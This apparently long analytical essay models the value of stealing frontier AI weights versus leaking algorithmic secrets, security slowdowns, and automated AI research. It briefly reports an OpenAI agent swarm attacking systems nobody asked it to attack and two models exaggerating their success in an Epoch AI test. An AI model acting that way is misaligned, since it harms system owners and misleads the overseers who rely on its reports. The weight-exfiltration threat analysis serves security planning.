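The model measures progress in months of the leading lab's work. A rival L months behind has today what the leader had L months ago, and both advance at the same pace. One unit of advantage means being one month further along than you would otherwise be, for one month.

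If the rival steals the leader's newest weights, it draws level at once. Its own work would have brought it to the same point in L months, so its advantage shrinks steadily from L months to zero. Over the whole period it gains

value of one weight theft = L² ÷ 2

With a seven-month lag, a theft gives an average advantage of 3.5 months that lasts for seven months, for a value of 24.5 units. The value is proportional to the square of the lag, so halving the lag cuts the value to a quarter. Estimates of the lag for the best Chinese models in early 2026 range from four to eight months, which puts the value of a theft between 8 and 32 units.

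Secrets can leak all year round, so the model treats them as a steady flow. Suppose that a share a of the leader's progress comes from secrets, and that each secret has a shelf life of s months before the rival would have found it alone. A rival that steals each secret immediately, but needs an uptake time of u months to turn it into a working model, gets the benefit s − u months early. The rest of its progress is unaffected, so the leak reduces its lag by

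a × (s − u)

Suppose half of progress comes from secrets, a rival needs three months to get a stolen method working (the uptake time), and a secret's shelf life equals the rival's lag. A rival seven months behind then gets half of its progress after three months instead of seven, which cuts its overall lag from seven months to five. A two-month advantage held for a year adds up to 24 units (two months times twelve). If the shelf life is no longer than the uptake time, the leak saves the rival no time, because it would have found the method itself by the time it got the stolen version working.

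| Lag without theft | One weight theft | A year of leaked secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 6 |
| 7 months | 24.5 | 24 |
| 24 months | 288 | 126 |

When the lag falls from two years to seven months, a weight theft loses more than 90% of its value and a year of leaks loses about 80%. This is a reason to spend less on security overall, but it doesn't clearly favour protecting weights over preventing leaks, or the reverse. With these inputs, a weight theft is worth at least as much as a year of leaks at any lag, and the two are equal at six months.

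That result assumes one weight theft a year and depends on the uptake time. At a four-month lag, cutting uptake from three months to one raises the value of a year of leaks from 6 units to 18, more than twice the value of a weight theft. Raising uptake to four months makes the leaks worthless. Epoch AI estimates that training a model with a new method might take three months, which suggests that many secrets are close to that four-month limit. Techniques that improve a finished model could be much quicker to use.

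The time a theft saves also depends on how early it happens. DeepSeek's R1 came about four months after o1-preview, but 14 months after OpenAI's early version. With a three-month uptake time, stealing the method on the day o1-preview was released would have saved DeepSeek about one month, while stealing it when OpenAI had its early version would have saved about 11. So a lab should guard a new method most closely before releasing a product that reveals it, and can probably relax afterwards.

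### What a slowdown costs

Security that slows research by 10% takes 1.2 months off the leader's lead over a year. The loss builds up gradually and averages 0.6 months, which over 12 months totals 7.2 units. At a seven-month lag, the security makes up for this loss if it prevents 30% of the leakage. At a 24-month lag, it needs to prevent only about 6%. At a four-month lag, it can't make up for the loss, because stopping every leak would save only 6 units.

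Weight security is harder to justify at short lags. At a seven-month lag, security that causes a 10% slowdown is worth adopting if it lowers the chance of a weight theft that year by about 30 percentage points. At a four-month lag, it would have to lower the chance by 90 points, which is possible only if theft is almost certain without it.

Protecting weights probably also slows research less than protecting secrets does, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect. If weight security slowed research by only 3%, the lab would lose about 2.2 units a year. At a four-month lag, that security would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of theft by at least 27 percentage points.

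Some weight protections could still slow a lab down a lot. In the level 5 design by Thiergart and colleagues, each enclave that holds weights has to fit inside one building, and staff must carry any large transfer between enclaves on encrypted physical media. This might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, though the team speculates that sites could exchange their training updates once a day on physical media. A lab that relied on distributed training might lose far more than 10% of its speed.

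One-year figures understate the longer-term burden of security. The leader loses the same amount to a steady leak every year, but a security slowdown leaves it further and further behind where it would have been. At a seven-month lag, the leader loses 48 units to two years of leaks and 28.8 to two years of a 10% slowdown, so security has to prevent 60% of the leakage to make up for the slowdown, compared with 30% over one year. After 20 months, the slowdown has shortened the lead by two months, as much as the leaks would have.

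This assumes that the rival keeps its pace when the leader slows down. A rival that relies on distilling the leader's models would have less to copy, so it would slow down too, and the leader would lose less of its lead. On the other hand, similar security measures probably won't slow the rival, because it is unlikely to adopt them. Dean expected Chinese labs to put little effort into secrecy while they were behind, since they would have few methods useful to the Americans and would gain more by sharing information among themselves.

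### A company's interest and a country's

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should accept strict security at its AI labs even if it slowed their research by 10%. He called the problem a tragedy of the commons. No single company might want to slow down, since it could lose ground to its competitors, but the country would benefit if every lab accepted the same friction. He thought that keeping a lead based on 90% of the original research speed was clearly better than having no lead because a rival had instantly stolen everything.

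That comparison assumes that everything leaks and that the thief can use it immediately (a = 1 and u = 0 in the model). A year of leaks is then worth 48 units even at a four-month lag, and a 10% slowdown is worthwhile if it prevents just 15% of them. So a short lag isn't enough to refute Aschenbrenner. His critics also have to show that stolen methods take months to use or account for only part of the leader's progress.

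Aschenbrenner also argued that labs would lose less speed overall if they tightened security early. He expected the US government to demand a crackdown eventually, and thought labs would find it much more painful to adopt extreme measures suddenly than to build up to them. He could well be right. For example, a lab would lose three months of its lead by working at half speed for six months, but 2.4 months by working 10% slower for two years.

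Brundage, considering a company's position, called a slowdown of around 50% "simply untenable". In the model, a slowdown that large causes a loss of 36 units in the first year, more than all the leakage at a seven-month lag. Aschenbrenner was defending a much smaller slowdown, so the two views don't conflict. Brundage thinks most security measures slow work by far less than 50%, but that adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive, so companies add them gradually. He also warns that some extreme measures could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect, because AI research, unlike looking after an old nuclear weapon, depends on conversation and open access.

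The two men are also concerned with different rivals. A company's closest competitor is usually another American lab, perhaps two months behind. Slowing down by 10% for a year uses up 1.2 of those two months. Preventing leaks to that competitor gains the company nothing if the competitor would need three months to use what it learned. For the country, what matters is the longer lead over foreign labs. If all the American labs slow down equally, only that lead shrinks.

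Securing one lab also protects the country less if the other labs stay vulnerable. Suppose three American labs have each discovered the same method, and each has an independent 50% chance of losing it to a foreign state this year. The chance that at least one loses it is 87.5%. Making one lab perfectly secure lowers that chance to 75%, while halving the risk at all three lowers it to 58%.

Google DeepMind (2025) made the same argument when it called security a collective-action problem, in which one developer's measures benefit society much less unless the rest of the field adopts them too. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in 2026, makes a similar point about some safety measures.

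Anthropic changed its commitments partly for this reason. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy committed it to protection at about RAND's fourth level once its models became dangerous enough, although a footnote let it do less if competitors did. Since February 2026 the company has only recommended this standard for the industry as a whole. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends protecting the weights of models that can automate AI research against theft by attackers up to top-tier states. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

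Williams and Freund largely accept the argument that everyone must act together, although a company that finds security expensive has an obvious motive to make it. They worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also point out that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Common rules could make security cheaper as well as fairer, because under Anthropic's recommendations, developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to defend their weights against each other.

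Brundage would rather reduce the burden of security than argue about who should bear it. He wants governments to fund research into security tools that every lab can use, and companies to publish what they learn. Single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many services, has made companies safer and saved employees time. If shared tools cut the slowdown from 10% to 5%, protecting secrets at a four-month lag would become worthwhile, provided it prevented 60% of the leakage.

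A country may also have to consider how its rivals would react to good security. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. If rivals can spy on the project, they may keep pace with it, and if they can't, they may use military force to stop it. A company protecting an ordinary commercial lead has much less reason to worry about this.

### When another theft is not worth the trouble

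A short lag also gives a thief less reason to steal. In Dean's forecast, part of the *AI 2027* scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), China is about six months behind until it steals the leading American model's weights in early 2027. One commenter on the scenario discussed why China would then stop at one theft: with China only two or three months behind for the rest of the year, a second theft would gain it too little to justify the higher cost and the time needed to prepare. In the model, too, a second theft is worth much less than the first, between 2 and 4.5 units compared with 18.

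A lab can make theft even less attractive by slowing down the copying. If copying the file takes c months, the model is already c months old when the thief gets it, and the value of the theft falls to

(L − c)² ÷ 2

In the scenario, the American lab closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so that another theft would take more than three months. A three-month delay makes stolen weights worthless to a rival three months behind. For a rival seven months behind, it cuts their value from 24.5 units to 8. Limiting outgoing data to one megabit per second would cut it further, to less than one unit, because a two-terabyte model would take about six months to copy.

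This is probably the best argument for cheap weight security when lags are short, because the lab only has to delay the theft until the model is nearly out of date. The argument doesn't apply to secrets, which take almost no time to send.

Another commenter was less optimistic about upload limits, because models may become smaller and thieves may find ways to compress them. A thief who already had a similar base model might also need only the results of the later training, which could be easier to extract. Any of these would shorten the copying time, so a lab would have to base its limit on the smallest file worth stealing.

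*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Banerjee, gives further reasons a thief might be disappointed. A state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. The weights would reveal the model's architecture but not much about how the lab trained it, unless the lab had trained the model on its internal documents. Other governments might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but they would have little reason to if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

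Banerjee, too, thinks the best target would be an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. Labs would probably tighten their security after a theft, so a thief might get only one chance, though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if there were many. A thief who expects only one chance has a reason to wait for a model that speeds up research. If thieves are waiting, the lack of confirmed thefts so far is weak evidence that a lab's later models will be safe from theft.

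### Different thieves, different priorities

The answer also depends on who the lab is worried about. The table applies the model to three hypothetical thieves, assuming as before that secrets account for half of progress and last as long as the lag.

| Thief | Lag without theft | Uptake time for secrets | One weight theft | A year of leaked secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival with ample compute | 4 months | 2 months | 8 | 12 |
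| Rival short of compute | 7 months | 5 months | 24.5 | 12 |
| Criminal group | 6 months, until an open-weight model matches the leader | Cannot train a model | 18 | 0 |

A rival with ample compute can test a stolen method quickly and train a large model with it, so secrets are a better target than weights. The case for putting secrets first is stronger than the table suggests if the rival is another American company, because using stolen weights in a product would be a big risk. Banerjee mentions that a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspicious product, but this test wouldn't reveal that a company had learned a method from a new employee.

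Weights look like the better target for a rival short of compute, but the table leaves out two things. The rival couldn't run the stolen model for as many users as the leader can, which makes the weights less valuable to it. It would also benefit more from methods that save compute than a rival with more compute would. If such methods raised the share of its progress that depends on secrets from half to three quarters, a year of leaks would be worth 18 units, which is closer to the value of the weights but still below it. But if the shortage of chips lengthened the uptake time to seven months, the leaks would be worth nothing.

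For a criminal group, weights are clearly the better target. Such a group might still benefit from a secret by applying it to an open-weight model or, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, by selling it to someone better equipped. But a group that wants a model for a single attack cares about whether it can get the model before everyone else has an equally good one, not about its average advantage over half a year, so the total of 18 units is a poor measure of how much harm it could do.

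A lab that is equally worried about all three should probably start with weights, because they are worth something to every thief and a limit on outgoing data is cheap. Spending heavily to protect secrets would be justified only if the lab were specifically worried about a rival that is close behind and has plenty of chips. Even then, a 10% slowdown would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least 60% of the leakage to that rival.

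### What the model leaves out

The model treats every month as equally valuable, which would be badly wrong if a small lead became decisive once AI systems did most AI research. It also assumes that both labs advance at the same pace. Aschenbrenner thought China might be able to build data centres faster than the United States and might be less cautious. If so, matching a US AI model through theft could be enough for China to win a race, even if the theft saved only a few months.

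The formula for stolen weights assumes that the thief merely uses the model and never improves it. A capable rival would probably train it further. If the rival can improve the stolen model at a fraction b of its normal pace, its advantage fades more slowly and the theft is worth

L² ÷ (2 × (1 − b))

If the rival progresses at half the normal pace, the value doubles to 49 units for a seven-month lag. At the full normal pace, the rival stays level with the leader and the advantage never fades. The rival would probably progress more slowly than that without the leader's methods, which is one reason stealing both weights and secrets could be worth more than the sum of stealing each alone. If the stolen model itself sped up the rival's research, the advantage could grow.

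Using measured lags may also make secrecy look less useful than it is. L is supposed to be the lag without theft, but leaks may already have shortened the measured lags. If leaks are as large as the model assumes, a measured lag of M months corresponds to a lag without theft of 2M − 3 months, so four months becomes five and seven becomes 11. A 10% slowdown would then be worthwhile if it prevented 60% of the leakage in the first case or 15% in the second. So the finding that secrecy can't be worthwhile at four months holds only if leaks haven't already shortened the lag.

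Better security could also lengthen a secret's shelf life. A rival often finds a method sooner if it has heard a rumour that the method works, even without knowing any details. A lab that stopped such rumours might extend a secret's shelf life from seven months to 12. Stealing the details would then save a rival nine months instead of four, so the lab would have more reason to guard the details.

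Assuming that every secret stays valuable for the same length of time overlooks the few that last much longer. Aschenbrenner gives an example from the race to build the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite absorbed few neutrons, which meant it could be used in a reactor. The following year a German physicist, Walther Bothe, measured the same property incorrectly and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans had no published result to correct the mistake, so they turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner says this doomed the German project. That is probably too strong, because the project also had far fewer resources than the American one.

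Fermi's secret was valuable because the Germans were pursuing the wrong approach without knowing it. An AI lab might similarly know that a method that seems to fail in small experiments works well in large ones. A rival that had already dismissed the method might not return to it for years, even if it was only a few months behind overall. If the lab could identify a few such secrets, it could restrict them to a small group and let most of its researchers work at full speed.

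## Whether a lead of months decides the outcome once AI does the research

Each month of a lead is equally valuable only while AI improves at a steady pace. Once AI systems do most AI research, each better model will speed up work on the next. A lab that reaches that stage six months before its rivals could make what would now be years of progress before they get there. A six-month lead would then mean a much larger gap in ability than it does today.

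### How the feedback loop works

When AI does the research, a cheaper way to run the model lets a lab run more AI researchers on the chips it already has. The same improvement would save money but add no researchers if people were doing the research. If a new method halves the cost of running the model, the lab can run twice as many copies, which should find the next improvement sooner. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

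Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how economists' models weigh these two effects. Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The outcome depends on a number called r, which researchers commonly estimate as

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

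If a lab doubles its research effort and its methods become four times as efficient, r is 2, because one doubling of effort produced two doublings of efficiency. In the simplest case, AI does all the research, the number of chips stays the same, and doubling efficiency doubles the research effort. Then

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so if the first takes four months, the second takes 2.8 and the third takes two. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so they take four, eight and 16 months. Davidson calls the accelerating case an intelligence explosion and the slowing case a fizzle, with the boundary at r = 1.

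Nobody knows what r will be, and past data may make it look too high because some methods help more in larger training runs, and labs have made their runs larger every year. In an example from Davidson with invented numbers, a lab trains a model in 2026 with three times the compute it used in 2025. Its 2025 methods would have needed 3.3 times as much compute as the 2026 run to do as well. With only 2025's compute, the new methods' advantage would be 2.5 times. Compute would hardly grow during an intelligence explosion, so the smaller number is the right one to use.

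Davidson thinks this is probably a minor problem, because AI companies likely measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. But a minor correction matters if r is close to the boundary. In the invented example, the correction would lower an estimate of 1.3 to about 1.

### What six months can contain

Suppose the leading lab automates its research on 1 January and then advances at five times its earlier pace. Its rival is six months behind and automates in the same way on 1 July, when it reaches the point where the leader was in January. By then, the six-month lead amounts to 30 months of progress at the earlier pace, about the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

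To see when the gap closes, suppose also that the leader hits a limit after a year and returns to its earlier pace, and that the rival hits the same limit six months later. The table gives progress in months at the earlier pace, starting from the leader's position on the first day.

| Date | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, first year | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 1 July, first year | 30 | 0 | 30 |
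| 1 January, second year | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 July, second year | 66 | 60 | 6 |

When the rival automates its research, the gap stops growing, but it shrinks only once the leader slows down. The leader therefore has an unusually large advantage for about 18 months, and for six of those months the gap is at its full size of 30 months. Whether that is long enough to be decisive depends on what the leader can do in that time.

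The limit could come from a shortage of ideas, as when r is below 1, or from a shortage of compute. Say researchers spend half of a ten-month project thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments to run. AI that does the first half ten times faster shortens the project to 5.5 months, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking and coding would at most double the pace, unless the AI also found a way to learn as much from fewer experiments.

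### How much faster research is going now

Recent estimates are closer to a doubling than to a fivefold increase. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the most detailed one, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. At twice the earlier pace, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a year did before.

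The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

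The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), has a less dramatic explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then continued at a steady rate. Anthropic's scores changed in much the same way in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later, in which case its progress won't necessarily keep accelerating.

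METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, though it agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, one of the best-funded labs needed about a year to get the full benefit of reasoning models, even though rivals produced their first ones within months of o1-preview. In that case, a thief who took OpenAI's detailed know-how in 2024, and not just the general idea, might have saved much more time than the release dates suggest.

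OpenAI's own data show a much sharper change. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss, reported as log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct next token, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40% to about 47%.

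*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, for METR) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take about a year at the new rate and nearly seven years at the old one.

Pretraining loss does not establish that a month at OpenAI is now worth seven. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this measure leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the next stage. The omission is large, since *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Such a slow baseline exaggerates any later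 improvement. Mowshowitz also mentions that Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

General measures of ability show no matching break in trend. METR has since hypothesized that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output before they answer, which could explain the mismatch (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

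The sharp bend in OpenAI's data may also have an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), and OpenAI's president described the model it trained around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied what it had learned in the meantime, and then used compute it had been unable to use well before. This seems quite plausible, and it would make the sevenfold figure a poor guide to how fast AI can do research. It would also mean that someone who stole OpenAI's pretraining methods that spring would have got two years of work at once.

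### How long a secret survives rediscovery by AI

If a rival's AI can work out a secret method in a few weeks, a lab gains little by guarding it. Two studies from October 2026 give rather different impressions of how close AI is to doing this.

*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn, tested whether AI could choose good experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, models and 24 human experts designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempt on each task. This efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. If it kept doubling at that rate for another year, it would grow 16-fold, although few trends that steep last long. When compute limits a lab's research, the lab needs to choose better experiments.

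In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI gave two models the harder job of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both exaggerated their success when they wrote up the results.

Epoch AI's result suggests that, for now, a rival's AI can try to rediscover a good secret and fail. A lab shouldn't assume that its methods have lost their value just because its rivals have capable models. But the test covered only one method, and a serious rival would spend millions on the search and have human researchers direct it. The rival might also find a different method that worked equally well.

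The two newer models Epoch AI tested did better, but they already had information about the human method. Their results are weak evidence about rediscovery, but suggest that a hint helps an AI doing research. Even these models did not fully solve the task, so the details seem worth protecting after the basic idea is known. As models improve, a competitor's AI might be able to fill in the rest from a rumour that would once have been too vague to help.

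The leading labs seem to think that even measurements of their progress could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it could speed up other developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing the loss data would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. Neither company has publicly estimated how many months such information would save a rival.

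### The case that a few months could be decisive

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the best-known argument that the next few years are unusually important. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes a future model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The chips that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Even a million copies working at 10 times human speed would do five million researcher-years of work in six months. Many would duplicate each other's work or wait for experiments, so the useful output would be much smaller. Still, no rival without such a model could match the effort by hiring people.

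In January 2026, Amodei thought AI this powerful could be one or two years away. He also wrote that China was several years behind in producing leading chips in quantity, and that the critical period would very likely fall within those years, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. His argument that a lead matters is therefore partly about chips, because a country with few of them might be only months behind in its models and still be unable to run millions of AI researchers during that period.

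By September, Amodei believed that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The swarm did little damage, but he worried that within six to 12 months a similar one could take over the entire internet. If he is right, AI agents could go from causing little damage to causing a catastrophe in a period as short as the best Chinese models' lag behind the frontier.

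Others expect the loop to speed up further in 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's projection, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of that year and do nearly all of it by the end. Such projections extend a short trend through a stage of research that AI has not yet reached. Forecasts have also been too low. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, less than METR's central estimate.

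In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. It isn't obvious how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, since wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics.

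The feedback loop only partly resolves this objection. Thirty months of progress is a large advantage, but in the example above that advantage is over in about 18 months, and a country still needs years to build factories even if a lab can improve software in weeks. Cyberattacks need little besides chips and software, so a short lead could be decisive there much sooner than in a war that depends on new weapons. If r turns out to be well below 1, the leader may never get far enough ahead for this to matter.

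### Using the leader's model to catch up

The economist Parker Whitfill has questioned whether using AI to build better AI would favour the leader at all. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower could then take GPT-8 and use it to build GPT-9. The follower would have the lead and would have spent far less, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the size of the lead depends heavily on whether and when the leader sells its automated researcher. If the leader sells it to everyone on the first day, the rival speeds up too, and the gap stays at six months of earlier progress. Both now work at five times the earlier pace, so the lead in time shrinks from six months to about five weeks. If the leader waits two months before selling, the gap grows to 14 months of earlier progress and then stops growing.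 If the leader never sells it and the rival has to build its own, the gap reaches 30 months.

Whitfill's stronger conclusion, that the follower would take the lead, could be right only if the follower had more compute than OpenAI, or if the money it had saved on research paid for a bigger training run. Otherwise the follower couldn't overtake OpenAI, which would also be using GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and would have started first. Most followers have less compute than the leader.

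The usual reply to Whitfill is that leading labs don't have to sell their best models. They can keep those for internal use and sell weaker models, narrow models or finished products. They could also cap each customer's usage, since running a large team of AI researchers takes a lot of compute and would be hard to disguise as ordinary use. OpenAI already hides its reasoning models' full chains of thought so that competitors can't train on them, and labs keep some of their best models to themselves for at least a while.

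A lab that holds back its best models loses revenue, especially when customers can switch to a lab that is only weeks behind. So a follower's access to those models will probably depend on how close the leading labs are to each other. With three American labs weeks apart, a follower can expect to rent something close to the best model. If one lab pulls far ahead, it can hold back more without losing as many customers, and its rivals may have to catch up without access to its best models.

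Keeping a model internal also makes its weights more attractive to steal, because a rival that can't pay to use the leader's automated researcher may see theft as the only way to start its own feedback loop in time.

### Stealing the researchers

The weights of an ordinary model soon go out of date, but someone who steals an automated AI researcher gets a workforce that can build the next model. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's worst case was that China would steal the weights just as the leader's research was about to take off, and immediately automate its own. That would erase the American lead even if China had been far behind.

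*AI 2027* describes a more modest version of the theft, in which China steals a model that triples the pace of the leading American lab's algorithmic progress but still doesn't catch up because it has less compute. In the scenario's security forecast, Dean reasons that a lead in AI that speeds up research can compound, so American companies should have enough reason to restrict their data centres' fast connections even while China is about six months behind.

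The two versions differ mainly in how much the thief can do with the model. The next table uses the same lab as before, which automates its research on 1 January and advances at five times its earlier pace. Its rival steals the weights that day and draws level. The table shows how far behind the rival is on 1 July, depending on how much progress it can make with its chips.

| Rival's situation | Rival's pace | Gap on 1 July, in months of earlier progress |
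|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1× | 30 |
| Theft, almost no spare compute for research | 1× | 24 |
| Theft, much less compute than the leader | 2× | 18 |
| Theft, as much compute as the leader | 5× | 0 |

The paces are guesses, and the table favors the thief by leaving out the time needed to put the stolen model to work. Still, a rival with plenty of compute keeps the whole benefit of the theft, while one that only doubles its pace falls three months further behind every month. For a country as short of chips as China, a single theft would probably narrow the gap for a while without closing it. Policies that limit a rival's chips therefore also limit the damage from a theft, which helps labs that doubt they can keep their weights safe.

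Limits on outgoing data become more useful as research speeds up. If copying the model file takes two months, the leader makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in ten. If copying takes six months, the rival in this example has already automated its own research and gains nothing from the theft. But an old copy still has some value to a rival that would otherwise have taken much longer to build an automated researcher, because it can use the copy to start automated research and then improve the model.

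Labs also have less time to respond to a theft. Dean expects the US government would learn of one within a month, and even a top-priority effort would then need about 12 months to raise weight security from level 3 to level 5. At five times the earlier pace, the leader would make as much progress in those 12 months as it used to make in five years, while the most capable states could still steal its weights. Good weight security therefore has to be in place before the research is automated.

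### Weights first, secrets soon after

Greenblatt would want level 5 security for the weights by the time AI makes AI research ten times faster. By level 5, he means that even one of China's three highest-priority cyber operations of the year would have an 80% to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. Soon after that, he would want the same level of security for algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised use inside the lab, such as a foreign state secretly running its weapons research on the lab's computers.

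Greenblatt distinguishes ten times the progress from ten times the research labour. He thinks fully state-proof security may be less essential with ten times the labour if something else, such as compute, holds progress back. In the ten-month project example, making labour ten times as fast made research only 1.8 times as fast. He would still want level 5 security, because ten times the labour would be a very large change.

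A commenter with a background in formal security systems replied that no lab would adopt the isolation this requires, and that even the measures for level 5 would fail against a state that made the theft one of its highest priorities. The commenter preferred to prepare for what happens after a theft. This view may be too pessimistic about cheap measures that only slow a thief down, but it's a fair objection to any plan that depends on the weights never being stolen.

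Current estimates are well short of Greenblatt's trigger, but labs may reach it before their security is ready. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If Todd's projection is about right, AI will do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. The SL5 Task Force's target date for security is 2028 or 2029.

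Secrets come soon after weights in this order because automated research produces them faster. If research runs at five times the earlier pace, a spy who copies one month of a lab's findings gets what used to take five months to discover. A rival that still relies on human researchers would take as long as before to find these methods itself, so each theft saves it more time. Pachocki thinks there could be a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news. If so, weak security would be especially damaging that year.

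The value of secrets could fall again once the rival has automated its own research. A method that used to take it seven months to rediscover might take 1.4 months if its research ran five times faster, which is less than the roughly three months it might need to train a model with a stolen method. The Epoch AI test suggests that rediscovery is still much slower than that. A rival short of compute would also rediscover methods slowly because it couldn't run enough experiments, even if it used the leader's own AI models as researchers. So a lab that has lost its weights to such a rival still has good reason to protect its secrets.

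Automation could make that protection easier, because a lab where AI does most of the research can share its secrets with fewer people. Dean expects the number of employees with broad access at the leading American lab to fall from about 2,000 to 200 during 2027, and to around 100 by the end of the year. If each of those 100 had a 1% chance of being compromised, at least one probably would be. But most of the secrets would then be in the AI systems' code, records and working notes inside a data centre, where the lab can restrict and log access, which it can't do with human memory.

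## Whether a longer lead makes the leader more careful

A lab with a lead can try to extend it, or use some of it to make its next system safe. Its safety margin is the time it can spend on safety before a rival overtakes it. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that this margin is one of the main reasons to invest in security. He thought a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable chance of getting safety right, while a lead of one to two months would leave no room for it. A leader with more time could do six more months of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It could also develop defences against a newly invented weapon, or give human decision-makers time to think.

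The best Chinese models are probably four to eight months behind, which falls between his two cases. Whether a lead of that size makes anyone safer depends on how long the safety work takes and whether the leader would choose to do it.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

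score = c − s

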